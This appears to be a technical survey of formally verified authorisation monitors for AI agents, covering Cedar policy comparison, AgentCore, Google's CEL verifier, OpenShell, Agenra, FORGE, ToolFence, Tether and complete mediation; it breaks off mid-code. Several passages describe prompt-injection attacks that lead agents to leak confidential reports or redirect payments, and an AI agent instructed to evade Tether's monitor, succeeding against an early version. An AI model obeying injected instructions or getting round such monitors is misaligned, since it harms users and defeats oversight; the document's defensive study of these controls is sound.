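Policies change often, and a reviewer usually wants to know what a change will do. A solver can answer with two queries. One looks for a request that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't, and the other looks for the reverse. The results give four possible verdicts:

| Is there a request that only the new policy allows? | Is there a request that only the old policy allows? | Verdict |
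|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

AWS illustrates the method with a rule about bulk discounts. The old rule permits a discount on orders of at least 50 units, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An editor then adds a condition that makes the rule longer and makes it look stricter, so that the exception applies only if the order includes a limited-edition product and also exceeds 200 units.

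Let q be the quantity, and let L mean that the order includes a limited-edition product. Then

Old = (q ≥ 50) ∧ ¬L

New = (q ≥ 50) ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200) = (q ≥ 50) ∧ (¬L ∨ q ≤ 200).

A request that only the new rule allows must fail Old even though q ≥ 50, so L must be true. New then requires q ≤ 200. The newly allowed requests are therefore exactly the limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 units, such as the order of 73 in AWS's example. No request is allowed only by the old rule, because L would have to be false to satisfy Old and true to violate New. The verdict is therefore "more permissive".

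The editor's mistake is easy to make. Adding a condition to the `when` part of a permit rule can only shrink the set of allowed requests, but adding one to the `unless` part can only enlarge that set, because it narrows the exception. In a forbid rule, both effects are reversed.

A change can also remove access by accident. AWS describes a photo-sharing service whose single rule lets people view their own photos and any public image file. An engineer splits it into three simpler rules: owners may view their photos, anyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The comparison returns "less permissive" because the ban also locks owners out of their own private photos. Limiting the privacy condition to the rule about image files makes the two versions equivalent. Equivalence only shows that the new policy behaves like the old one, so any mistakes in the old policy remain.

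The shop can use the same comparison to enforce its $100 limit. An engineer saves the standard rule as a separate policy and compares every proposed policy with it. If the result is "equivalent" or "less permissive", no customer can get more than $100 in one refund or a refund on another customer's order. The comparison would have returned "more permissive" for the goodwill rule, and the shop could have stopped that rule before release.

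### Checks when rules are written, attached and enforced

AgentCore is Amazon's service for running agents, and its gateway sits between an agent and the tools it calls. In December 2025, Amazon announced a policy feature for the gateway in *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents*. The feature uses Cedar and checks rules at three points.

A developer can write rules in Cedar or describe them in English for a language model to translate. AgentCore generates a schema from the tool descriptions and uses it to reject any rule that names a tool or argument that doesn't exist. The solver then checks each rule for likely mistakes. One of AWS's examples requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", so it can never match. Another permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, so it always matches. If a language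 model drafted the rule, these findings go back to it for correction. The corrected rule may still not express what the developer meant.

When the developer attaches the rules to a gateway, AgentCore analyses them together. In AWS's example, a permit rule allows gold customers refunds below $100, while a forbid rule blocks refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they leave gold customers with no refunds. If the analysis finds such an error, AgentCore does not attach the policy and returns a description of the problem.

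The open-source analysis tool looks for four defects of this kind, and it can detect each by showing that a formula has no solution. In the table, P is the permit rule under examination:

| Defect | Formula with no solution |
|---|---|
| Impossible condition: the rule can never match | P |
| Shadowed permit: another permit rule Q already allows everything that P allows | P ∧ ¬Q |
| Forbid override: a forbid rule F blocks everything that P allows | P ∧ ¬F |
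| Complete denial: the policy blocks every request for some action | the whole policy, restricted to that action |

The repaired goodwill rule is a shadowed permit, with the standard rule as Q.

The gateway doesn't need a solver while the agent is running. It puts the actual values from each tool call into the rules and gets "allow" or "deny". When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway can also evaluate the policy with the arguments left open and hide any tool that the policy would deny regardless of the arguments. The refund tool stays on the list because some refunds are allowed, but the gateway must still check each call.

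These automatic checks have no information about the shop's intended limit. If the developer types 1000 instead of 100, the rule still passes every check for defects, because it can match, doesn't always match, and conflicts with nothing. To catch the extra zero, an engineer has to state the limit a second time, in a query or a ceiling policy.

### Invariants for Google's expression language

Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) is a small language for conditions, used for example to decide which programs may start on a cluster of computers. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (August 2026) introduced a verifier for CEL that uses the solver Z3.

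The verifier can check whether two expressions are equivalent. In Google's example, an agent simplifies a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 only in production. The new version reads `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`. Because CEL applies "and" before "or", the production condition now covers only port 80. The verifier returns port 443 outside production as a counterexample. It can also check whether an expression is always true. In another example, a rule's author assumed that every port is either above 1024 or at most 80, and the verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample.

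An engineer can also attach invariants to a policy, each with assumptions and assertions. The verifier must show that whenever the assumptions hold, so do the assertions. For the shop, this might be

```
invariants:
  - id: refund_cap
    assume:
      - 'request.amount > 100'
    assert:
      - 'rule.result == false'
```

The verifier looks for a request that satisfies the assumptions and violates the assertions. Google's example assumes that a request has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, and asserts that the policy refuses it. The policy's opening condition admits privileged programs into production without checking either fact, and the verifier finds such a program. One risk of this format is that an engineer may write an assumption that no request can satisfy, such as that the amount is both above 100 and below 50. The invariant then holds for any policy.

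CEL lets programmers add custom functions, which makes it harder to analyze than Cedar. Suppose the shop's rule allows larger refunds when a custom function `isTrusted(user)` returns true. A solver that doesn't have the function's definition can set the result to true and report a $5,000 refund as a violation, even if the real function would never return true for that user. Google's verifier tracks whether a possible violation depends on such a function and returns "inconclusive" if it does, so every violation it reports is real.

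Google says this verdict keeps false alarms from halting a company's release process. But a rule with an inconclusive result is still unproved, so a team that releases it has no guarantee about the $5,000 refund.

The verifier also searches nested data, such as lists of lists, only to a depth that the user can configure, because a solver may never finish reasoning about all possible depths. The search provides no evidence about structures deeper than that. This doesn't matter for a refund with a customer, an order and an amount, but it might for a rule about a deeply nested document.

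### Keeping new permissions inside a maximum

An agent that works for hours may need access that nobody foresaw. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, applies solvers to the resulting permission changes as part of work on OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents. OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, and a supervisor outside the sandbox checks the agent's network requests against a policy.

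The operator sets a maximum policy, and OpenShell's prover checks whether a proposed policy allows any action that the maximum doesn't. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the prover either establishes that the proposed permissions stay within the maximum or identifies a concrete action that exceeds it. That action gives a reviewer much less to read than two long configuration files would.

*feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* (zredlined, 2026), a draft from June 2026, describes a prover that represents each network action with six variables: the acting program, host, port, network layer, method and path. Suppose the shop's maximum lets the agent read order records from the payment company, which means GET requests on paths that begin with `/orders/`. A request to use POST on `/refunds` exceeds the maximum, and the solver returns that method and path.

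A request at the network layer can look narrower than it is. If the agent asks for a plain connection to the payment company's host, the request includes no method or path. But the agent could then send anything through that connection, including refunds, and the supervisor would no longer inspect methods and paths. The draft therefore treats a plain connection as including every web request to that host, so permission for particular web requests never covers the connection.

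The draft also compares a candidate policy with the agent's current one and scores the added access. An exact address adds little to the score, while a broad pattern or a switch from inspected requests to a plain connection adds more. A low-scoring addition might then pass without human review. The solver proves what access has been added, but people choose the scores, and no proof shows that a low-scoring addition is harmless.

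The June model did not yet cover some features, including deny rules, ranges of network addresses and the details of tool calls in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The prover returns "unsupported" for these and doesn't approve the change. This caution is necessary because, if the operator's maximum allowed a host but denied one of its paths, a prover that ignored the denial would overestimate the maximum and could approve access to the forbidden path. Google's "inconclusive" also marks questions that the solver can't settle, but OpenShell treats that uncertainty as grounds for refusal.

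In November 2026, OpenShell announced that it would adopt Cedar for its sandbox policies. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives three reasons: policy comparison is decidable in Cedar, Cedar is an open industry standard, and it offers a path to *temporal* policies, which restrict the order of events. The first reason is the most relevant to the prover, which mainly compares policies. Cedar's translation also covers forbid rules, which the June draft could not yet handle. That same week, the CNCF accepted OpenShell into its Sandbox, the foundation's entry level for projects (CNCF, 2026), so it now hosts both OpenShell and Cedar.

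### AWS Greenlight

In early December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts and checks rules for agents. Greenlight blocks all tools and network destinations by default. As Pogorelec reports, a language model drafts rules from material the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and checks for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls the new rules would have blocked. Greenlight sends approved policies to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox, for enforcement.

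The shop could use the recorded calls to find rules that are too strict. If a proposed rule would have blocked forty legitimate refunds last week, the manager will probably notice. But the records, like test cases, are only a sample, so they can't show that the rule allows every legitimate refund.

*AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Greenlight also searches for sets of permissions that together could enable an unintended action. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email could leak the records, even though each permission might be harmless alone. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), considers this one of three additions to what AgentCore already did. The other two are that the solver explores the possible orders of tool calls before the rules take effect, and that a rule can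 depend on what has already happened in the task.

Dickson also points to assumptions in AWS's documentation. The analysis assumes that a tool's report of its own actions is true, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings. The analysis is inconclusive on some questions, and a result about one gateway doesn't establish that the agent can't reach another.

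The point about spelling also applies to AWS's discount rule. The rule denies the discount to orders whose product types include the exact text `limited_edition`, and the model supplies the list of types. If the model writes `limited edition` with a space, or leaves the type out, the order gets the discount. The comparison that found the order of 73 units was still correct, because it concerned the text in the request rather than the actual products.

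### A thousand refunds of $100

For the shop's refund policy, the solver has proved that

for every request x, if the policy allows x, then the amount of x is at most $100.

This statement does not limit how many requests the policy allows. Cedar stores nothing between calls, so a policy that allows a $100 refund on order 8812 will allow the same refund again a minute later if the program supplies the same facts. A thousand such calls would pay out $100,000, and each would comply with the rule.

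The shop's program could include the total already refunded on the order in the context, as it would the current time. The Cedar rule could then require `context.refundedSoFar + context.amount <= 100`, and the solver could prove facts about that rule too. But the solver does not check that `refundedSoFar` is correct. If the program never updates it, it stays at zero and all thousand refunds still pass, so proving the per-order limit also requires verifying the code that keeps the total. Other products, such as AWS Dogwood, track earlier events themselves. *AI Agent Authorization Beyond Authentication* (McDaniel, 2026) describes Dogwood as authorisation with state.

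## Permissions that are used up and rules that depend on history

A Cedar policy gives the same answer whenever the program supplies the same facts, but many instructions require an answer that depends on what has already happened. Suppose an office agent has to email a report to Alice under three rules: send it once, send it only to the address that the company directory returned, and send nothing outside the company after reading confidential data. The monitor may then have to allow an email call at one moment and refuse an identical call at another.

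A deterministic monitor can do that only if its state has changed between the two calls. Each rule needs its own piece of state:

| Rule | What the monitor must record | When the record changes |
|---|---|---|
| Send once | The number of sends so far | At each approved send |
| Only to the address that the directory returned | That address, or the fact that there is none yet | When a directory lookup returns |
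| Not after reading confidential data | Whether the agent has read any | When the agent reads a file |

Four systems from 2026 keep these records inside the monitor instead of leaving them to the surrounding program. For two of them, Agenra and Tether, the developers also proved facts about the monitor in Lean.

### The records behind one email

Shivakumar and colleagues designed Agenra as a policy language with its own monitor. In their main example, an agent must send Alice the public fields of a private report, at most once. It has separate tools to read the report, copy only the approved fields (Sanitize), look up Alice in the directory, extract her address, and send email. A sixth tool reads outside content, where an attacker may have planted instructions to send the raw report or use a different address.

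The monitor labels every stored value, for example as Public or Confidential. When a tool combines values, the result takes their most sensitive label, so pasting the public summary into the full report produces a Confidential value. Only tools that the application has declared trusted to lower labels can do so, and in this example the only one is Sanitize. The monitor also records which earlier calls each value came from and the order of all approved calls.

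The address has a placeholder called a *slot*, which is empty when the task begins. Only a successful call to the designated lookup can fill it, and the monitor blocks every send until then. A later lookup that returns the same address changes nothing, but if it returns a different or malformed one, the monitor closes the slot for the rest of the task. An attacker's document made to look like a directory entry therefore has no effect on the slot, although a compromised directory could still supply the wrong address.

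Agenra's confidentiality rule is more precise than "not after reading". The agent passes only the names of stored values, so the monitor can distinguish the summary from the report and allow the summary to be sent even after the agent has read the report. However, the agent can't write the body of the email itself. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that no outgoing email contains a value derived from a confidential source, except through a declared release such as Sanitize. In the proof, each source starts with its own label, each later value gets a label at least as sensitive as those of its inputs, and sending requires the label Public. Without a declared release, a value that can be sent therefore can't come from a confidential source. The result assumes that the source labels are right, that the monitor tracks every input of every tool, and that Sanitize really removes the private fields.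 Lean checks a restricted form of the result for the monitor that actually runs.

### Two lists and a charge that stays

A permission in Agenra names an action, the resources it may affect, any limits on the arguments, and a quota, which is the number of times the permission may be used. One list of permissions belongs to the user, and the application sets a second list as a ceiling. Each list has its own counters. If the user permits two sends and the application permits one, the monitor refuses the second send.

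For each call, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. It goes down each list in order and reserves one use of the first permission that matches and has a use left. An email to two recipients needs two uses, even if both addresses are the same.
2. If either list has no suitable permission for any part of the call, it cancels all the reservations and refuses the call.
3. It checks the labels, the origins of the arguments and any rules about earlier calls.
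4. If everything passes, it makes the charges permanent, and only then does the tool run.

A tool failure doesn't bring the use back, since the message may have gone out anyway.

A compiled Lean program makes these decisions while the agent runs. Python code translates the policy, passes each call to Lean and runs the tool, and the proofs assume that this code is correct. Workflows of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds in total, which is up to twice as long as with a monitor written only in Python but negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

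Quotas can also limit amounts of money, though crudely. The shop could permit five refunds of $1 to $100 each, which caps the total at $500. But five refunds of $10 would use up the permission after $50. Agenra's proofs also don't cover counters that reset at midnight.

### A wider permission that blocks work

Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, with the permissions listed in that order. The agent can still delete A first and then B. When it deletes A, the monitor skips the B permission and uses up the A permission, so the B permission is still available for the later call.

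Now someone widens the B permission to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, the monitor searches the list from the top, finds the widened permission first, and uses it up. When the agent then asks to delete B, the monitor refuses because the only permission left is for A.

| Calls, in order | "B once", then "A once" | "A or B once", then "A once" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | Both allowed | B refused |
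| B, A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| A, A | Second deletion refused | Both allowed |

The edit only added a file to a permission, but it broke a legitimate workflow and allowed a forbidden one. A solver that compares the two versions one call at a time, as Cedar's does, would report "more permissive". Without quotas, that would mean everything that used to work still works, but with quotas an early call can use up the permission that a later call needs. Running the agent once can also miss the problem, because nothing looks wrong if B happens to be deleted before A.

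The shop could make the same mistake. Suppose a customer has bought a kettle and a toaster, and the agent may refund each order once. If a manager widens the toaster permission to cover both orders, refunding the kettle first may use up that permission and leave the customer unable to get a refund for the toaster. The customer could also get two refunds for the kettle by asking twice.

Putting the narrow permission first would allow the sequence A, B, but the agent could still delete A twice. For other permissions, no order or other deterministic rule for choosing which permission to use up will work for every agent. Suppose one permission covers A or B, once, and another covers A or C, once. One agent will request A and then B, and another will request A and then C. The monitor has the same information about both when they request A, so a deterministic rule must make the same choice for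 both. If it uses up the "A or B" permission, the first agent's request for B fails, although using up the other permission would have let it succeed. If it uses up "A or C", the second agent's request for C fails in the same way.

Shivakumar and colleagues take this argument from Barth and Mitchell's 2006 work on digital-rights licences and check it in Lean. The argument assumes that charges are final. A monitor that could move the charge for A to the other permission once B arrived would serve both agents. Agenra doesn't do this, because the order of the list is meant to determine which permission a call uses. Moving charges also wouldn't stop the agent in the earlier example from deleting A twice. Preventing that would take a separate limit for each file.

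### Checking a change before it takes effect

Since some workflows can always be lost, Agenra checks each revision of a policy for losses. The new policy *preserves* the old workflows if it admits every sequence of calls that the old one admitted, given the same results from the tools. There may be too many sequences to test, so Agenra looks for a *simulation*, a relation between the old counters and the new ones. The relation must hold for the starting counters. Whenever it holds and the old lists allow a call, the new lists must allow that call too, and the relation must still hold afterwards. By induction, the new policy then admits every sequence that the old one admitted, however long.

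When the only change is a higher quota, a simple relation works, namely that every permission has at least as many uses left under the new policy as under the old one. If the old policy counts a call against permission j, then j also has a use left under the new policy, so the search down the list stops at j or earlier.

- If it stops at j, both counters fall by one and the relation still holds.
- If it stops earlier, at permission k, then k matches the call and the old policy must have skipped it because it had no uses left. The new policy can spend a use of k and still have at least zero. At j, the old policy has lost a use and the new one hasn't.

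The same argument covers new permissions at the end of a list. Swapping two neighbouring permissions is also harmless if no call can match both. Agenra recognises revisions built from these steps by their structure. For other changes to finite quotas, a Python program proposes a relation, and Lean checks every pair of counters in it, so nobody has to trust the proposal. No such relation exists for the widened deletion permission, because after the agent deletes A, the old policy still allows B and the new one doesn't.

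Shivakumar and colleagues tried the method on 51 revisions, which included all 24 orders of a list of four permissions, plus additions, removals and edits. A separate program explored every sequence the old policy allowed and found that 21 revisions preserved them all and 30 lost at least one. Agenra certified all 21 revisions that preserved every sequence, 16 by structure and 5 by a proposed relation. It certified none of the other 30.

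The zero out of 30 is expected from the proof, so it mainly tests the code. The 21 out of 21 is more informative, because the method can fail to certify a harmless change. But the researchers wrote the revisions themselves, and everyday maintenance may produce harder ones. In the one real case they found, Dyad, an open-source app builder, had raised its free quota from five messages to ten, and Agenra certified the increase. That certificate covers only successful messages within one period, because Agenra's model doesn't return the quota when a message fails or reset it after a time, as Dyad does.

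A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, adding another "A once" permission to the end of the deletion list preserves every old workflow but lets the agent delete A twice. An engineer therefore also has to search for forbidden sequences, and the search time grows quickly with the number of events covered. For the report task, covering six events meant visiting about 67,000 states and took less than a second, while covering eight meant visiting 12.3 million and took over two and a half minutes. Checking a revision took about a tenth of a second.

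The certificates' most important assumption is that the monitor handles one call at a time, and each call finishes before the next begins. Overlapping calls need a separate argument. The certificates also assume that the task starts afresh, the tools stay the same, and outside services give the same results under both policies.

Trials with live agents are less informative about Agenra than the proofs are. In 20 attacks, an unguarded Qwen model sent the raw report 15 times and an unguarded Hermes model sent it once, while neither sent it with Agenra in place. A guard handwritten for this one task did equally well. The attacks also distracted the agents, which finished their work in only 5 and 10 of the 20 runs, with or without a guard.

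### Following influence through several agents

Some rules depend on what influenced an action, and those influences may involve several agents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor for such rules that was originally called the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems.

FORGE keeps a graph of events, such as messages, tool calls and tool results. Each new event is linked to the earlier events that may have influenced it. When a language model writes a message, for instance, FORGE links it to every message that the model had in its input. The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a language in which facts and if-then rules produce further facts. In the shop, a rule against leaking customer records might be

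```
Tainted(e) :- OutsideText(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Private(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).
Private(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Private(f).
Deny(a)    :- OutsideEmail(a), Tainted(a), Private(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is text from outside or if it depends on a tainted event. Because the rule for `Tainted` refers to itself, it follows influence through any number of steps. If the agent reads a delivery note written by an outsider, looks up a customer record and then tries to email an outside address, the email is both tainted and private, so FORGE blocks it.

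A plain log of events in time order would be a poor substitute for the graph, because it doesn't show which events are linked. Suppose one agent is reading customer records while another writes the shop's newsletter. The newsletter would look suspicious in a log because it comes after the records, but the graph has no link between the two, so the newsletter can go out.

The graph also supports rules about approval. Palumbo and colleagues applied FORGE to a system of agents that study drug side effects, where an agent needs a supervisor's approval before it queries a government database. The approval is valid only for the session in which the agent obtained it. In another deployment, a coding agent may publish its changes only if security scans have covered every recent edit, so a scan that ran before the last edit isn't enough.

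Evaluating Datalog rules on a finite set of facts always terminates, so the monitor always reaches a decision. With 32 agents running at once, the monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds to decide. The rules are less suited to quotas because they work with facts that are true or false, so a limit on calls per hour currently needs extra bookkeeping by hand.

Palumbo and colleagues argue from the design that an action the policy denies can never run, provided that every relevant action reaches the monitor and the graph omits no relevant event or link. Their argument treats the monitor and the code that builds the graph as part of the trusted base, whereas Agenra's Lean proofs cover much of the code that makes the decisions.

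FORGE's tests are broader than Agenra's. The agents in the drug study queried the database without approval 40 times in 15 runs without FORGE, and never with it. Their conclusions were correct in all 15 runs either way. On simulated airline customer-service tasks, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with FORGE, even though both groups of agents had the airline's rules in their prompts. A refusal comes with an explanation, so an agent that has broken a rule can try again to do the task properly. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports the earlier version's main result as a rise in policy compliance from 48% to 93%, with no violations in monitored runs. Compliance would be 100% if it meant only the absence of violations, so the 93% presumably measures something more.

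Security required a larger tradeoff on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the results of an agent's tools. FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Most of the remaining 0.9% were attempts that FORGE had blocked but the benchmark still counted as successful. The rest involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check.

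### Free uses and held uses

An attacker can sometimes do harm through a tool the agent is allowed to use. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a $100 bill, the attacker can change the recipient and leave the tool and the amount the same. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) prevents this by tying each permission to particular argument values.

Before the agent reads anything from outside, a separate language model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. A permission requires each argument to be either an exact value from the request or a value that a named tool returned during the session, though it can allow any value for harmless arguments. An attacker's text never reaches this model, but the model can still make mistakes.

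ToolFence then represents the permissions as tokens in a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens sit in places and a step can occur only when the right tokens are available. The tokens carry data, such as the recipient and the amount. One place records how far the task has progressed, another holds the permissions, and a third holds the results of tool calls. A payment needs a permission token for the same recipient. If a poisoned web page names a different recipient, that name goes into the place for results and can't become a permission.

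Each permission token has two counters, one for free uses and one for held uses. To approve a call, the monitor checks the conditions and moves a use from free to held in one indivisible step, and then the tool runs. What happens to the held use depends on the outcome:

| Outcome of the call | ToolFence | Agenra |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded | The use is spent | The use is spent |
| It certainly never ran | The use becomes free again | The use is spent |
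| Nobody knows | The use stays held | The use is spent |

ToolFence handles permission uses the way the spend ledger handles dollars. It reserves each use and releases the reservation only when it is certain that the call never started. This saves permissions that Agenra would waste, but ToolFence has to trust the receipts that record each call's outcome. If a receipt falsely showed that a payment never ran, ToolFence would allow a second payment.

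If the task turns out to need a permission that the original list lacks, another language model, isolated from the agent, can grant it. When Li and colleagues removed this feature in one experiment, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. But the feature also makes the monitor's permissions only as reliable as that model's judgement.

Li and colleagues define the net mathematically but don't prove that their program follows it, so the evidence for ToolFence comes from tests. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, and the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. On another benchmark, removing the checks on argument values raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%, which suggests that those checks provide most of the protection.

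To measure what each kind of memory contributes, the researchers also collected 285 unauthorised calls and tightened the permissions step by step. Permissions that named only a tool let through 89% of these calls. Adding the source of each argument reduced this to 81%, adding the stage of the task to 41%, and adding the number of uses to 1.8%. The researchers had constructed some of the calls to come at the wrong stage or to repeat a used permission, so the sizes of the last two drops depend on how many such calls they added. The five calls that still got through all came from one task, in which the user's own request named the attacker's account as belonging to a new landlord.

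ToolFence did worst against attacks that spread their instructions over many emails, calendar entries and files. These attacks succeeded against Qwen3-max 76.3% of the time without ToolFence and 29.4% with it. They can still succeed partly because they make a harmful step look necessary for the task. The reviewing model then grants permission for the step, and the monitor correctly enforces that mistaken permission.

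### Labels that follow files

The monitors above receive tool calls with named arguments. A coding agent may instead run arbitrary commands, and the text of a command doesn't reliably show what it will do. *Tether*, by Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's system calls and translates them into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits the actions, Tether applies the changes to the original file system; otherwise it discards them.

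The state consists of a label for each file, a label for everything the agent has read, and the agent's current privileges. Suppose the agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. It would also block the second upload if the data had passed through ten temporary files on the way.

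Tracing can't show exactly which data a program used, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data from the first as having moved to the second. This avoids missing leaks but causes false alarms. For example, a search through all files on the machine also opens the secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

Lean checks several general facts about Tether's policy language, for policies with any set of labels. Adding a permissive rule can't cancel a refusal, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. The proofs about the 24-rule policy, which the tests also use, cover seven specific guarantees, including that secret data never leaves the local machine and its network, and that an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights. The language can't yet count actions,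 so Tether can't enforce a "send once" rule or a spending limit.

The researchers replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether stopped all 344 attacks that could be expressed in terms of its actions and wrongly interrupted 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. A commercial coding tool that used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge each command stopped 91.6% of the same attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the model's instructions included Tether's policy, the tool stopped 89.2% of the attacks and interrupted 3.5% of the harmless runs.

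Tether's figures look better than they would be in general use, for two reasons. The researchers refined the policy on runs from these benchmarks, so false alarms may be more frequent elsewhere. They also left out attacks through databases and background programs, which Tether can stop only by blocking those channels entirely, and attacks that depend on meaning, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require judging content, which no monitor of this kind can do.

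The translation from operating-system requests to actions has not been proved correct. The researchers tested it by generating random chains of file operations, carrying them out in many different ways, and comparing Tether's labels with the correct ones. They also told an AI agent to get past the monitor. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after repairs. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. The successful attacks did not invalidate the Lean proofs, which apply only to the actions that the tracing reports.

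## Showing that every action passes through the check

A monitor enforces its rules only on the calls that reach it. If the shop's monitor refuses a $5,000 refund but another part of the program can still pay it, the refusal doesn't protect the shop. The access guarantee therefore needs complete mediation, which means that no action can reach a connector without passing the monitor, and proofs about the policy don't establish that condition.

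### Three requirements from 1972

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel how to stop a user who wrote programs to get at secret files. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposes a *reference monitor* that compares every use of a program, file or device with a list of what the user may do. The monitor must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

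In the shop, "always invoked" applies to every program that can issue refunds, including the agent's refund tool, any script that retries failed refunds overnight, and any web page where staff issue refunds by hand. Under Anderson's rule, a program that can act without the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

"Tamper-proof" means that the agent can't change the monitor's code, its policy, or records such as the day's total. An agent whose only tool issues refunds has no way to tamper with these, but one that can run code written by the model might. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, points out that many safety checks are libraries inside the agent's process, where the agent's code has the same privileges as the check and can disable it. Son's monitor runs in the operating system's kernel, where that code can't reach it. For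 many systems, a separate process with its own permissions would be enough.

The size requirement makes a proof feasible. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson uses "small enough" to mean capable of being proved. The shop's refund check might take a few hundred lines. The web server and agent framework around it are far too large to verify, so they should have no part in the decision.

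Anderson's example of failure is GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system acted for the user. Treating the operating system as the monitor didn't help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify. Every known attempt by expert teams to break into systems of that period had succeeded. Anderson adds that a failed attempt would have proved little, since the team might have missed a flaw.

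Today's agent frameworks mostly leave the check to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. All three let a developer choose which tools the model may call, but by default none checks the argument values in each call against a policy before running it. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's standard code redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A deterministic check in front of the tool blocked the same call. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also finds no built-in authorisation in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen. None of these products is presented as an authorisation system, but a shop that relies on one to authorise calls has no monitor.

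Even a small monitor needs careful checking. Testing with 48 hostile inputs revealed that an early version of Mellafe Zuvic's check accepted one kind of malformed amount. The repaired version accepts an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the ceiling, and it refuses the call if any error occurs.

### Four ways to rule out other routes

Mellafe Zuvic's check can run inside the application, in a proxy beside it or in a central gateway, and the guarantee is the same as long as every call with side effects passes through it. Ciliberto and colleagues add that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, and they count as "the agent" the model, the code that drives it and every process that these start. Engineers have four main ways to establish this, each with its own assumptions:

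| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the monitor holds the service's credentials | The service rejects requests from anywhere else | No other copy of the credentials exists, and the service always requires them |
| The network permits no other route | The agent's machine can't connect to the service directly | The network rules are right, and no permitted destination forwards the agent's messages |
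| Only the monitor can create the value that a connector requires | Code that skips the check doesn't compile | The compiler is correct, and no code contacts the service without the connector |
| A static analysis finds every call to the connector | Each call comes after a check | The analysis misses no call, and the shop runs the code that it analysed |

Credentials are a good place to start for refunds, because the payment company rejects any refund request made without the shop's secret key, whatever code sent it. OpenShell applies this method to agents in sandboxes. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's supervisor keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox and inserts them only after a request has passed the checks. However, copies of a key tend to turn up in logs and old configuration files. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, limits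 the damage from a leaked key by making each credential expire when its task ends and tying it to a second key that the model never receives.

Some harmful actions need no credential, such as posting customer records on a public website. Network rules can prevent these by letting the agent's machine connect only to the monitor, and the rules also cover any process the agent starts. But encryption usually hides a message's content from the network, so a firewall can detect that a message is going to the payment company but not whether it requests $60 or $6,000. The shop therefore needs the network rules to force traffic through the monitor, and the monitor to check the amount. Silverlock recommends building the two so that a fault in one doesn't disable the other.

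A gateway, whether Amazon's AgentCore or one the shop builds itself, covers only the traffic routed through it. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026) is a proxy between the model and its tools, and it achieves complete mediation only if the deployment has no alternative path. The proxy can't establish that condition by itself. For example, web searches that a model provider runs on its own servers never cross the shop's network.

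Listing every path an action can take helps test the claim that all actions pass through the check. In the first version, Son claimed to mediate all 123 paths between an agent and the system. In the revised version, Son withdraws that claim and lists 59 paths, 6 of which reach protected resources without passing through the gateway. The revised result is less impressive but more useful, because engineers can see which six paths to close.

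### Making the compiler require an approval

A type system can rule out unchecked calls within a program. In Rust, the shop's refund code might look like this in outline:

```rust
mod refunds {
    pub struct Approved { order: u64, cents: u64 }

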